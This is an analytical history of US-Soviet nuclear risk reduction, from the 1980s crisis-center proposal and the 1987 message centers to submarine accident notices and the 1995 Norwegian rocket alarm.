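In 1982 Senators Sam Nunn, John Warner and Henry Jackson proposed a joint US-Soviet crisis control center to prevent misreadings like the one behind the Soviet alert during Able Archer the following year. In 1987 the two governments agreed on something much smaller, a message center in each capital. In the meantime, Americans argued about whether cooperating with Moscow on nuclear dangers could itself do harm, and scholars began to check the older agreements for signs of such harm.

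### From a crisis center to two message rooms

Nunn and Warner formed a working group, which issued an interim report in 1983. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the report called for centers that would watch around the clock for events that could lead to nuclear incidents. The two sides could use the centers to explain actions that might be misread, stay in contact during an act of nuclear terrorism, and discuss each other's nuclear doctrines and forces. All of this would be voluntary.

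In 1984 the two senators sponsored a resolution urging President Reagan to negotiate. Gottemoeller and Zhukov credit the crises of autumn 1983 with adding momentum. The most likely influence was the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner that September, because the public did not learn of Petrov's false alarm until the 1990s. In the resolution, the senators also expressed concern about terrorists with nuclear weapons. This was a version of the problem of third-party attacks, which the Soviets had wanted to discuss in 1970 when the Americans were wary.

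Barry Blechman and Michael Krepon, who had worked with the group, made the fullest case for the idea in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1986). They argued that neither government had an institution dedicated to reducing nuclear risks, so other duties would always push the subject aside. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 support their argument. Officials at the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House all dealt with the alarms, but apparently none had the job of deciding what to tell Moscow.

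Blechman and Krepon wanted the centers to begin as a "clearinghouse" for information, including notices that existing agreements already required. Foreign and defense ministers would meet once a year to set the agenda. Over time, the staffs would plan together for nuclear terrorism and other emergencies, and train teams of crisis specialists. Blechman and Krepon also hoped that regular technical work would protect risk reduction from swings in US-Soviet relations.

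Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed at their Geneva summit in November 1985 to explore the idea. Negotiators settled the terms on 4 May 1987. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1987), the White House credited Nunn and Warner with a "particularly helpful role". It named the heads of the American delegation as Robert Linhard, a White House aide, and Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense who had been one of the fiercest critics of arms control.

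### Perle's argument about lulling

Perle had told Roy Gutman, a *Newsday* reporter, in February 1983 that his main objection was that democracies make sacrifices for defense only if they feel threatened. Each time the United States seemed to be cooperating with the Soviet Union, he said, "we diminish that sense of apprehension" (quoted in Lewis 2009, *The Lulling Effect of Arms Control*).

For an agreement to do harm in this way, voters have to notice it, conclude that Moscow has become less dangerous, and want less defense spending, and Congress has to follow them. The effect also has to be one-sided, because if Soviet leaders relaxed as much as American voters, both countries might spend less without either becoming weaker. Perle's reference to democracies suggests why he expected an imbalance, since a Soviet government could keep building weapons whatever its citizens felt.

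The argument is plausible for a summit treaty on missiles but weaker for a technical agreement that few voters will hear of. However, Perle said "every time", and a long series of small agreements could conceivably create an impression of friendship.

A more serious problem is that fear does not always make people want more weapons. In the early 1980s many Americans feared nuclear war, and large numbers joined the nuclear freeze movement, which wanted both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In November 1982 voters approved freeze proposals in most of the states that had them on the ballot. The public's fear had become an obstacle for a president who wanted to build new missiles, and calming voters might have made them more willing to pay for defense.

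Blechman and Krepon listed the reassurance of "concerned publics" among the benefits of the centers, so they were promising the effect that Perle feared. Their disagreement depended on whether the reassurance would be justified. The public would be right to feel calmer if the centers lowered the risk of war, but not if they did little. Someone who doubted that the centers would work therefore had more reason to worry about lulling.

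Jackson, one of the Senate's leading skeptics of arms control, co-sponsored the original proposal, so opinion did not divide neatly between hawks and doves. Lewis writes that Perle had learned his trade from Jackson. Jackson evidently thought a crisis center was different from a treaty limiting American weapons.

Many conservative complaints of the time applied only to treaties that limited weapons. Asman (1983), in *The Limits of Arm Control*, published by the Heritage Foundation, argued that more than a decade of talks had achieved little arms control and had mainly assured Soviet superiority in important areas. A message center could not give Moscow an advantage in missiles, whether or not the SALT agreements had.

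Perle's part in the 1987 negotiations does not show that he had changed his mind. Leading the delegation gave him a chance to keep the centers modest, which would make them attract little attention. He may also have seen value in a better way to exchange notices. The Soviet delegation also insisted on a narrow role for the centers, so Perle was only partly responsible for the result.

### Deception, spying, mixed signals and allies

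Blechman and Krepon acknowledged four other risks. Moscow could use the centers to spread disinformation or to collect intelligence on the United States. Messages sent through the centers could add to confusion about Soviet intentions, and the centers could complicate American relations with other countries. The general reply was that all four came from the US-Soviet relationship and existed without the centers, and that professional American officials could manage them.

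This reply works fairly well for disinformation, since Soviet officials could already lie through their embassy, the press or the hotline. But after years of accurate notices through a routine channel, American officers might be more likely to believe a false one that explained away preparations for an attack.

The fear of spying was more reasonable when the proposal was for a joint center, which could have brought Soviet officials into the place where Americans were handling a crisis. Blechman and Krepon removed most of that danger by proposing separate centers, each staffed by its own country's people. Liaison officers from the other side's embassy would be admitted only under "controlled escort".

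Governments that use several channels risk sending mixed signals. In October 1962 President Kennedy received two letters in two days from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who demanded more in the second. Kennedy's advisers had to guess which letter reflected Soviet policy, and another channel could have given them a third version to interpret. Blechman and Krepon therefore advised against using the centers to settle disputes. National leaders would still rely on diplomats and the hotline, while specialists would use the centers for technical facts, such as the details of a nuclear power plant accident.

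This division of labor reduced the risk of confusion but limited what the centers could do in a superpower crisis. On the night of 24 October 1973, Washington had several ways to reach Moscow but chose to alarm it instead. A center staffed by technical experts would probably not have changed that choice.

The American political scientist Charles Hermann gave some support to the worries about deception and confusion in *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations*. He expected adversaries to use deception and misinformation in a crisis, and thought that tired officials with little time to check information could make poor decisions. The objections are therefore strongest in an emergency, which is also when supporters hoped an extra channel would be most valuable.

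Blechman and Krepon had the weakest answer to the problem of third countries. Annual ministerial meetings and joint planning for emergencies could have revived the West German fear, familiar from 1973, that Washington was giving Moscow a say in its allies' defense. More professional conduct would not have removed that fear. A center that only passed on agreed notices gave allies much less reason for suspicion.

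Critics could also answer the claim that the risks already existed by arguing that the benefits did too, because Washington and Moscow could already send each other urgent technical information. Blechman and Krepon's best response was that the centers would add staff who worked on nuclear risks every day and might notice problems and prepare answers that busy officials elsewhere would miss. When the negotiators narrowed the centers' role in 1987, they reduced most of the risks but also gave up much of this benefit.

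### How far Reagan was answering the freeze movement

The Reagan administration had begun making its own proposals before the Nunn-Warner group reported. In a speech on arms reductions on 22 November 1982, less than three weeks after the freeze votes, Reagan proposed several confidence-building measures, including advance notice of major military exercises. He also announced in the speech a plan to deploy 100 MX missiles, a large new type with up to ten warheads each, in closely spaced silos.

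A State Department cable in the Reagan Library's *CBM (Confidence Building Measures)*, a file of declassified papers, records the Soviet response. Dobrynin asked Secretary of State George Shultz about the speech over lunch the next day. Most of his questions concerned the missile, such as whether the new silos were consistent with the SALT agreements and whether Washington might defend them with anti-ballistic missiles. He also asked why Washington had proposed the notices of exercises.

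Soviet leaders had reason to doubt Reagan's motives, because he had offered to reduce their anxiety about American forces in the same speech in which he announced a missile that increased it. The cable also shows that Soviet defense minister Dmitry Ustinov had called the MX a "challenge" to the Soviet Union, and that American officials told their ambassador to reject his charges.

Domestic opinion probably influenced the speech, given its timing. Reagan had to persuade Congress to pay for the MX when many voters wanted to stop building such weapons, and safety measures helped him present his policy as moderate. But this evidence is circumstantial. A president who sincerely wanted to avoid an accidental war would also have had good reason to propose the measures when nuclear dangers were in the news.

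In April 1983 the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, sent Congress a report with four proposals: a faster hotline, better communications for the two embassies, a joint military communications link, and an international convention on nuclear terrorism. Reagan endorsed them on 24 May, three weeks after the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution. On 22 June Richard Burt, an assistant secretary of state, presented the three communications measures to Oleg Sokolov, a senior Soviet diplomat in Washington. Sokolov repeated that Moscow was interested in the hotline, but he thought it unlikely to change its position on the other two. He was curious about the terrorism convention because it would be something new, and wanted to know exactly what Washington intended.

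The private records show more practical work than a publicity exercise would have needed. Officials from five agencies agreed on secret terms of reference for the military link, which the national security adviser, William Clark, approved on 26 July. Linhard drafted several of the memoranda and asked to join the first talks in Moscow. Four years later he co-led the negotiations on the centers, which suggests a lasting interest.

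The records also show poor coordination. Linhard and a colleague complained that Burt's approach had caught the White House staff completely off guard because nobody had let them review it first. The agencies also went on planning the military link after Soviet officials had indicated that they did not want it. This may have been patient diplomacy, or some officials may have cared as much about being seen to make an offer as about getting an agreement. In 1984, Moscow and Washington upgraded the hotline, the improvement Soviet officials had said they wanted.

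Soviet doubts continued as the discussion moved to the centers. In 1986 Blechman and Krepon reported that Soviet commentators were unsure what the centers would do and skeptical about why Washington had proposed them. Soviet officials, like the American critics, worried that the other side might misuse the centers. Blechman and Krepon predicted that the Kremlin could accept the idea if Washington addressed that fear and relations improved substantially. Relations did improve, and the two governments signed the centers agreement three months before they signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles.

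In 1983, when better communication seemed most urgent, the two sides could agree to discuss little beyond the hotline. They created the centers only once the danger was falling. These events do not fit the idea that risk-reduction agreements protect cooperation from bad relations. An existing institution might still survive a later downturn, but the proposal's history suggests that it is hard to start one during a crisis.

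### Testing for lulling

By the mid-1980s scholars had enough history to examine Perle's claim. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned a study of past agreements, *Superpower Arms Control*, edited by Carnesale and Haass (1987). Sean Lynn-Jones wrote the chapter on the "lulling and stimulating effects" of arms control. The chapter's title allows for the possibility that an agreement could increase support for defense, the opposite of what Perle predicted. *Foreign Affairs* summarized the book's answer to whether agreements led the United States to spend less on defense: "Not by the book's evidence—quite the contrary."

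The agency that paid for the study had an institutional interest in finding that arms control was harmless. But its director under Reagan, Kenneth Adelman, was skeptical of arms control, so he had little reason to want that finding.

Arms-control agreements may coincide with higher defense spending because presidents have to bargain to get them approved. *Ratification Premium*, a later study in the journal *World Politics*, compares how presidents sought support for four arms-control treaties. The Republicans Richard Nixon and George W. Bush had little trouble, while the Democrats Jimmy Carter and Barack Obama had to offer substantial concessions to influential supporters. Carter came close to trading higher defense spending for Senate approval of SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting strategic weapons, before a series of crises intervened.

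This mechanism makes the budget evidence harder to interpret. Suppose a treaty makes voters feel safer, and senators who fear that result demand more money for defense in return for supporting the treaty. Spending then rises even though the public feels safer. The increase would refute the prediction that the country will spend less, but not the claim that agreements reduce people's sense of danger. The fear of lulling could even help keep lulling from reducing the budget. Opinion surveys from before and after an agreement would test the psychological claim more directly, if researchers could separate the agreement's effect from that of other news.

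The defense budget is also a noisy measure of lulling. American defense spending, adjusted for inflation, fell in the early 1970s, just as Washington and Moscow signed several major agreements. The United States was also withdrawing from Vietnam at the time, so the fall is not clear evidence of lulling. Spending then rose steeply in the early 1980s, while the agreements of 1971 to 1973 were still in force. That rise followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and Reagan's election, so it does not show that the agreements stimulated spending either. Congress had already begun to cut defense budgets, amid concern about the federal deficit, before the two countries signed the 1987 centers agreement.

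Small agreements are even harder to test. The 1971 accidents agreement came so soon before the first limits on strategic weapons that nobody can isolate its effect on budgets or polls. That agreement, the 1973 prevention agreement and the centers agreement all took effect on signature, so presidents did not need to promise new weapons to win senators' votes. Because such promises are the most likely reason for treaties to stimulate spending, a finding that treaties do so may not apply to these agreements.

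But they also lacked most of the publicity that could have lulled the public. A secret list of code words could hardly have made voters complacent. The prevention agreement is the best candidate for having done so, since it had a grand title and a summit ceremony. Even so, it alarmed its critics in 1973, and Nixon was willing to order or accept a nuclear alert four months later.

An agreement could also lull the people who watch for attacks. But in the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the danger was, if anything, that people reacted too readily. Those incidents don't rule out a small loss of vigilance, but they make a large one unlikely.

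### The incidents-at-sea agreement as a comparison

Scholars who wanted an example of a successful small agreement usually chose the incidents-at-sea agreement. It had a clear purpose, and the two navies had used it regularly for more than a decade.

American and Soviet ships had begun to meet more often as the Soviet fleet grew, and there were several collisions and unsafe flights close to ships. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* cites the historian David Winkler, who attributes the rise in incidents to the naval buildup that Admiral Sergei Gorshkov led after the Cuban Missile Crisis. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Incidents at Sea Agreements*, Washington proposed talks in March 1968, but Moscow did not accept until November 1970. Delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. Gorshkov signed the resulting agreement for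 the Soviet Union and John Warner, then secretary of the navy, for the United States. Warner therefore had direct experience of such an agreement when he took up the idea of crisis centers ten years later.

The rules require ships to follow the ordinary international regulations for avoiding collisions. A ship watching another must stay far enough away not to endanger or hinder it. Crews may not simulate an attack by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, and they may not shine searchlights at a ship's bridge. Pilots must take particular care near ships, and may not fly aerobatics over them or drop objects near them. The rules do not set a minimum distance in meters, so captains have to use judgment.

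Each navy must also warn mariners, normally three to five days ahead, of activities on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft. After an incident, the two sides exchange information through their naval attachés. Their officers meet once a year to review how the agreement is working. A 1973 protocol, described by the Federation of American Scientists, extended the ban on simulated attacks to nonmilitary ships.

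| | 1971 accidents agreement | Incidents-at-sea agreement |
|---|---|---|
| How often it applies | Rarely, in an emergency or before some missile launches | Whenever ships or aircraft operate near each other |
| Who can see a breach | Sometimes only the government responsible | Usually both crews |
| Who decides what to do | Political leaders, often at night and in a hurry | Captains and pilots with standing orders |
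| What happens afterward | Consultations if both sides agree | Exchanges between attachés and a yearly review |

These differences make the naval agreement easier to keep. If a Soviet destroyer cuts across an American ship's bow, the American crew can photograph it, and the US Navy can complain within days. Each navy also has an immediate reason to comply, because its own sailors could die in a collision and the other side can easily retaliate. The benefits of admitting a computer error to a rival are much less certain.

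The agreement did not stop deliberate harassment altogether. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022) reports that Washington accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations between 11 and 18 April 1980, and two more before the end of the month, after the US Navy sent the *Harlan County* to watch Soviet antisubmarine exercises in the Barents Sea. These were American accusations, and the ship was observing an area where Moscow was trying to protect its missile submarines. Still, eight alleged violations in sixteen days suggest that Soviet commanders were willing to bend the rules when they thought something important was at stake.

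American naval officials protested to the Soviet attaché in Washington. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the annual review due to open in Moscow on 12 May. Relations were already poor after the invasion of Afghanistan, and civilian officials at the Pentagon also had doubts about holding the meeting. The two navies still kept the review process going. The reviews gave them a regular place to discuss such complaints, whereas the signatories of the 1971 accidents agreement had no equivalent for discussing unreported false alarms.

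In 1983, John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, called the agreement "a good example of functional navy-to-navy process" and said that this part of US-Soviet relations was "getting better rather than worse", according to the Federation of American Scientists. In 1985 he said the frequency of incidents was "way down". Lehman had an interest in praising a process that his own department ran. But he was also a prominent advocate of a larger navy and an aggressive maritime strategy, so he was unlikely to praise cooperation with Moscow for its own sake.

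A fall in incidents does not prove that the rules caused it. Governments tend to negotiate after an unusually bad period, and such periods are often followed by better ones anyway. Crews may have become more skilled at operating close together. The Naval Historical Foundation notes that the Soviet navy adopted a strategy of protecting its missile submarines in defended waters near home. This strategy may have kept some Soviet ships away from American ones on the open ocean. The end of the Vietnam War also removed one place where the two fleets had often met. Navies may also have changed what they counted as an incident once they had to report on the subject every year.

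Lehman was still reporting progress in 1983 and 1985, when relations were bad, so better relations cannot explain the whole record, though they could explain an improvement in 1972 or 1973. A smaller Soviet fleet cannot explain the progress either, since Gorshkov continued his buildup through the 1970s. The most convincing test would compare incidents with the number of close encounters, so that a drop in contact would not be mistaken for better behavior. Even without that number, the case for this agreement is stronger than the case for the 1971 one, because its rules banned specific acts that had caused trouble and both sides could see whether crews obeyed them.

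### The verdicts of the late 1980s

Lynn-Jones called the naval agreement "A Quiet Success for Arms Control" in the title of a 1985 article in *International Security*. The quietness matters to the argument about signaling because naval officers met without much publicity, so neither government could gain much applause from the meetings, and both had less reason to cancel them as a public protest. The agreement's low profile also made it unlikely to lull anyone into complacency.

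In 1988 Alexander George, Philip Farley and Alexander Dallin edited *U.S.-Soviet Security Cooperation*, a large volume of case studies. With these cases, scholars could compare many attempts at cooperation and ask which kinds of agreement lasted, instead of arguing about arms control in general. Two agreements from the same brief period of détente had already had different results. The naval rules, which set modest, specific duties, continued to affect daily behavior, but the 1973 prevention agreement, which promised more, had little influence on the first crisis it faced.

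By the time the governments created the centers, experts expected less of them. Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite the judgment in a 1987 National Academy of Sciences report that the centers "might function more effectively for crisis avoidance" than for managing a crisis in progress. They also note that Blechman and Krepon had expected most of the work to be technical and take place before a crisis. On this view, the negotiators had kept the most useful part of the idea.

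Hermann was less impressed by the 1987 agreement, which he called "a pale version" of the senators' proposal, though he thought it showed that both governments recognized the problem. He saw more substance in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, because it removed American Pershing II missiles that could have destroyed much of the Soviet command system with little or no warning. Notifications cannot remove a leader's reason to strike first if he fears losing control of his forces within minutes.

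Hermann was more concerned that other developments were making crises more dangerous. Some new weapons threatened the other side's forces more, and military alerts, command systems and war plans could all add to the pressure to act quickly. He warned that the two countries might face a greater risk of war in a future crisis unless they reversed these trends. If he was right, even a message center that worked well would offset only a small part of the added danger.

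Even Blechman, who had done as much as anyone outside Congress to promote the centers, titled his 1988 article on them "A Minimal Reduction of a Major Risk". He was judging the agreement's design, since the two centers were just starting work and had not yet handled an accident.

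## Accident reports and routine notices, 1986-2001

By the time Blechman gave this verdict, Moscow had already reported one serious accident to Washington, before the centers existed. On 3 October 1986, missile fuel leaked into a launch tube on the Soviet submarine K-219 and exploded. The submarine was patrolling about 600 miles northeast of Bermuda, within missile range of the United States. It carried 16 ballistic missiles, 16 torpedoes and about 30 nuclear warheads, according to the National Security Archive (2016). Three men died in the explosion and fire. A fourth, Sergei Preminin, shut down the reactors but could not get out and died. The submarine surfaced, and its crew spent three days trying to save it.

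### What Moscow said about K-219

According to Bernews' *Kremlin Files Shed New Light On Sub Disaster* (2019), President Reagan was at Camp David preparing a radio address about his coming Reykjavik summit with Gorbachev when he received a phone call relaying an urgent message from the Soviet leader. In *Diary Entry* (1986), Reagan wrote that Soviet ships were on hand and that there was no danger of a nuclear accident. He added, "Seems Chernobyl had an effect."

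The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1986) gives the fullest account of the notice's contents. Moscow assured the White House that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, an accidental missile launch or radioactive contamination. Reagan sent his regrets for the deaths and offered American help. Contemporary accounts describe the notice only as a message from Gorbachev, so it is unclear whether it came over the hotline or through an embassy.

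The timing is also uncertain. The National Security Archive dates the notice to 3 October, but Reagan recorded it on the 4th. The later date fits the Monitor's report that the message arrived two hours before the Soviet news agency TASS announced the accident on Saturday the 4th. TASS said the fire started on Friday morning, according to Stars and Stripes' *Soviets report 3 killed in fire on nuclear sub* (1986), so Moscow probably waited about a day before sending the notice.

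A White House spokesman nevertheless praised the Soviets for informing Washington very promptly. They had been prompt compared with their response to Chernobyl. After the reactor there exploded in April 1986, Soviet authorities said nothing publicly for more than two days, until after Sweden had detected the fallout. But a day would have been far too long if American officers had been trying to decide whether a missile from the submarine was an accident or an attack.

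Washington could check Moscow's account of the accident independently. The crew of an American patrol plane saw smoke coming from a large hole in the submarine, according to Time's *A Scary Accident at Sea*. After the submarine sank, the State Department said that nobody had detected radioactivity in the air or sea. The White House's *News Summary* (1986) also quotes Vice Admiral Powell Carter, who put the likelihood of a reactor leak or a nuclear missile explosion at "none".

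Moscow gave up little by reporting such a visible accident. A Western military expert quoted in Stars and Stripes guessed that the Soviets were admitting to the fire because the whole world already knew. But a plane's crew could not see whether the fire threatened the other missiles or whether the reactors were safe. Moscow addressed both questions in its message, and American measurements later supported its assurance about radiation.

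Yuli Vorontsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister in 1986, later contradicted the assurance about launches. At the 1997 Washington premiere of a film about the accident, he said there had been a real danger of an uncontrolled attack on three American cities, according to the Norwegian environmental group Bellona. He also said he had taken part in a closed Politburo meeting on the accident. This is thin evidence, since he was speaking eleven years later at the premiere of a dramatization, and American statements in 1986 treated the weapons as safe. If he was right, though, Moscow falsely reassured Washington about the most important fact.

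### Preparing the second notice

K-219 sank at 11:03 a.m. Moscow time on 6 October. The minutes of that day's meeting of the Politburo (1986), the Communist Party's top decision-making body, show how Soviet leaders decided what to tell others.

Gorbachev thought the first report had been a success. He told his colleagues that Reagan had thanked them and that the Americans had offered help and announced in advance that their planes would be in the area. He proposed doing the same again by informing the Americans, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, through TASS, the public. Leaders of other socialist countries would get a message too. Andrei Gromyko insisted on a TASS statement so that the Soviet people would know about the loss, and Gorbachev wanted the news on radio and television that day.

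They then discussed how much to admit. Gorbachev first suggested saying that a nuclear explosion was ruled out but that radioactive material might escape at great depth after some time. Gromyko wanted to add that any leak would not be large enough to be dangerous. Gorbachev then offered a vaguer sentence saying that experts were studying the consequences, and Prime Minister Nikolai Ryzhkov preferred it.

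The navy chief, Admiral Vladimir Chernavin, gave them more detail. He said conventional explosives equivalent to 40 kilograms of TNT might go off under certain circumstances, but they would not cause a nuclear explosion. Corrosion would eventually release some radioactivity, which would not reach the surface. Gorbachev then said the message should state that there was no threat of a nuclear explosion or nuclear contamination. That was a reasonable summary for people on the coast, but it left out the slow leak he had been willing to mention a few minutes earlier.

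He also wanted to protect the wreck. He asked what the Americans could learn by raising it, and suggested discouraging them by saying that Moscow was preparing further measures of its own. The worry was unnecessary, because Pentagon officials said they had no plans to recover the submarine and would learn little of military value from it.

American crews had already watched the submarine sink by the light of Soviet flares when the Politburo approved this second notice, so Washington could have learned little about the sinking from it. The notice let Moscow say publicly that it had nothing to hide, which was a political signal, but the statement was also largely accurate and useful to anyone worried about fallout.

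### Whether the 1971 agreement played a part

No Soviet leader mentions the 1971 accidents agreement in the minutes, and no known message from either government cites it. The State Department's *Index* to its published documents on US-Soviet relations from March 1985 to October 1986 lists only one document under the agreement. That document predates the submarine accident and is also listed under Chernobyl. The volume is a selection, so officials may have discussed the agreement elsewhere.

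Soviet officials may have thought Article 2 did not apply, since it covers only incidents with a possible nuclear detonation. Moscow's message passed on its experts' conclusion that no nuclear explosion was possible, and by that same conclusion Article 2 did not require the message. One could object that the experts needed time to reach that conclusion, and that in the first hours nobody could have been sure what a fire among nuclear missiles would do. On that stricter reading, Article 2 did require the message, and Moscow sent it late.

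Article 5, which covers optional messages to prevent misinterpretation, fits the facts better, and Gorbachev did roughly what it suggests. The 1976 protocol included a code for such a message, ATOM 666, but nobody is known to have used it.

The agreement's age is a stronger reason to doubt that it caused the report. It had been in force for fifteen years when K-219 became the first accident of its kind that Moscow officially confirmed. Podvig describes an earlier serious accident in September 1977 at Vilyuchinsk, on the Kamchatka peninsula, where sailors damaged a nuclear-armed missile while loading it onto a submarine. The missile caught fire and exploded, and its warhead landed undamaged in the water. The same agreement was in force in 1977 and 1986, so something else must account for most of the change in Moscow's behavior.

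Chernobyl is the most likely explanation. According to the minutes, a foreign official whom the translators identify as Raúl Castro had praised the report's speed to Dobrynin, because people had previously learned of such accidents from American media. On 26 September, a week before the fire, the Soviet Union had signed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which may be why Gorbachev thought of the IAEA.

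The Reykjavik summit, due to open on 11 October, gave him another reason. Western diplomats told the Monitor that Moscow wanted to keep relations steady until then, and the National Security Archive agrees that summit preparations influenced both governments. A cover-up discovered during the talks would have hurt Moscow. K-219 is therefore a favorable test of accident reporting, because Moscow had recently seen the harm secrecy could do and had a summit to protect. The incentives had favored silence in November 1979, when Washington did not report its false alarm.

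Reporting accidents was not yet routine. In April 1989 the attack submarine *Komsomolets* caught fire and sank off Norway. *Soviets Say 42 Killed Aboard Sub* (Randal, 1989) reported that it carried two nuclear warheads. Gorbachev sent brief messages to the leaders of Norway, Britain and the United States, and Moscow notified the IAEA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Sub Radiation Peril, Soviets Say*. Accounts of these messages do not mention the risk reduction centers, which had opened the year before.

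Two months later another Soviet nuclear submarine caught fire off Norway, and the Norwegian government complained that Moscow had not told it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fire Aboard Sub?*. Norway had no part in the 1971 agreement or the centers, so even under Gorbachev it had to rely on Moscow's willingness to inform it each time.

### How the centers handle a message

The centers were built for notices that do not depend on such willingness. When they opened, their main jobs were to pass on notices under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 1988 launch agreement. They had technical staff rather than the crisis specialists Nunn and Warner had wanted, and these staff sent and received information that diplomats had already agreed to exchange.

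Suppose the Soviet navy planned to test a missile in 1989. Officers would give the details to the Soviet center in the Ministry of Defense, where staff would put them into an agreed format and send them to the American center in the State Department. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the American staff translate incoming messages immediately and pass them to the relevant agencies. The Pentagon could then tell its warning crews when and where to expect the missile.

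Unlike hotline messages, the notices are in effect authorized in advance, so no one needs a senior official's permission to send one. A fixed format also makes ambiguous wording less likely and spares a government from deciding how much to admit.

But the centers control only the middle of this process. A notice can fail even when the link works perfectly, if the navy gives its center the wrong date or the Pentagon does not inform a radar crew. Moscow's choice of the Defense Ministry had an advantage because notices arrived in the same ministry as the early-warning forces, whereas in Washington diplomats had to pass them to the military.

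The centers later took on more work, though not the kind the senators had proposed. By 1997 the American center also handled notices under agreements on conventional forces in Europe and on chemical weapons. Governments evidently found it easier to add notices to a reliable existing link than to build another.

### What the message counts show

The American center exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year, about five a day. State Department official Eric Newsom said at the center's tenth anniversary that it had sent and received 15,000 notifications in support of nearly 20 agreements.

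If the two figures count the same kind of message, the yearly average after the first year was slightly under 1,500, even though the number of agreements had grown about tenfold. The number of notices depends mostly on what treaties require and on how many weapons there are to move, test or destroy, so this average doesn't necessarily mean the centers had become less useful. If a treaty requires governments to report every missile they scrap, they will send many notices at first and fewer as they run out of missiles to scrap.

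The counts are good evidence that the staff were well practiced and that Moscow kept sending information through the breakup of the Soviet Union, when many other institutions stopped working.

Routine notices are much weaker evidence about accident reports, because a message about a scheduled missile movement embarrasses nobody and the other side can often check it with satellites or inspectors. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest measuring how quickly the staff translate and distribute routine notices. It would also be useful to compare the missile launches each side detected with the notices it had received, and to check how many of those notices reached the radar crews in time.

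### What the 1988 launch agreement added

Missile tests suit routine notices because they are planned, visible and easy to mistake for an attack. Article 4 of the 1971 accidents agreement already covered some of them. The Reagan and Gorbachev governments signed a broader agreement at the Moscow summit in May 1988. The FAS account summarizes its terms.

| | 1971 accidents agreement, Article 4 | 1988 launch agreement |
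|---|---|---|
| Launches covered | Planned launches that go beyond national territory toward the other side | Every launch of a land-based intercontinental missile or a submarine-launched ballistic missile |
| Minimum notice | None | 24 hours |
| Required contents | None | Planned date, launch area and impact area |
| Channel | Any, with the hotline for urgent information | Risk reduction centers |

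The broader coverage meant that officials no longer had to decide whether a test was heading toward the other country, as Article 4 had required. A missile fired from a submarine into a distant part of the Soviet Union might not have required notice under that article, even though American radar operators would still see it rise from the sea.

The required contents are just as important. A radar crew can compare the announced date, launch area and impact area with the track on its screen, but could do little with a notice that Moscow plans a test sometime soon. Crews can also check whether earlier notices were accurate, so the sender builds a record over time. An attacker might try to abuse that trust, but announcing one missile could hardly make a large attack look like a test.

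At the summit, the two governments called the agreement a practical step against misinterpretation, miscalculation and accident. That description is more accurate than most summit language. But the agreement covered only long-range ballistic missiles launched by the two countries, so it did not apply to scientific rockets or to any rocket launched by a third country.

### The Norwegian rocket

At about 06:24 UTC on 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the upper atmosphere. The rocket was much larger than any previously launched from the site. It flew toward the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 kilometers, which brought it into view of a Russian early-warning radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola peninsula. By all indications, the warning system generated an alarm.

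Gottemoeller and Zhukov call this "perhaps one of the closest nuclear calls" so far. In their account, President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert. They write that he and his top commanders considered for several minutes whether to activate the nuclear briefcases, the portable terminals that connect leaders to the command system.

Podvig thinks the briefcases probably played no part in the incident. The idea that they did comes largely from Yeltsin, who announced the next day that he had used his to talk to the military leadership. No knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the briefcases on 25 January, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin on the 26th, after the incident. He was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya at the time, and a story about responding calmly to a missile would have made him look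 in command.

Early news reports were unreliable as well. The news agency Interfax, citing a Defense Ministry source, reported that Russian missile defenses had intercepted the rocket, although Russia had no such defenses in the region. Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later.

Even if Yeltsin did use his briefcase, the standard procedure would have allowed him and his commanders to issue only the preliminary command, which is not a launch order. No account suggests they issued it. Podvig's evidence is incomplete, and it includes a private message from another researcher and an oral history workshop held twenty years later. But his reading is more convincing because it explains both where the dramatic version came from and why the system would not have launched quickly. The rocket caused a real alarm but probably did not bring Russia close to nuclear war.

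### Would a risk reduction center have prevented the alarm?

Norway had announced the launch and the areas of sea where ships should watch for falling debris. The notice reached Russia's Foreign Ministry but apparently not the radar crews. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that it "seems fair to assume" the notice would have reached the right people if Norway and Russia had arranged to send it through the Russian risk reduction center.

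Part of this argument is convincing. The Russian center belonged to the Defense Ministry, so a notice sent there would have bypassed the Foreign Ministry. The center's staff routinely handled missile notices, whereas a diplomat might have filed a message about a weather rocket without realizing that the military needed it.

Moscow had a center in 1995, but it made no difference because Norway was not connected to it. For the center to help, Norway and Russia would have had to foresee the problem and agree on a new procedure. Countries often fix such gaps only after an incident, and Norway changed its notification procedure after this one.

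A notice delivered to the center would still have had to reach the radar site. Nobody has established where the original notice was lost. If it stopped at the Foreign Ministry, sending it through the center would probably have solved the problem. But if it reached the Defense Ministry and a headquarters failed to pass it down, using the center might have made no difference. Podvig's explanation, that the radar operators and perhaps the early-warning command center never received the notice, fits either possibility.

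The content of the notice also mattered. Sailors need to know where debris will land, but radar operators need to know how high the rocket will fly and what its track will look like. Those details were especially important because this rocket was larger than its predecessors, and a crew expecting a small one might still have been surprised. A notice modeled on the 1988 launch agreement would have been more useful than a mariners' warning, and adding a brief description of the trajectory would have improved it further.

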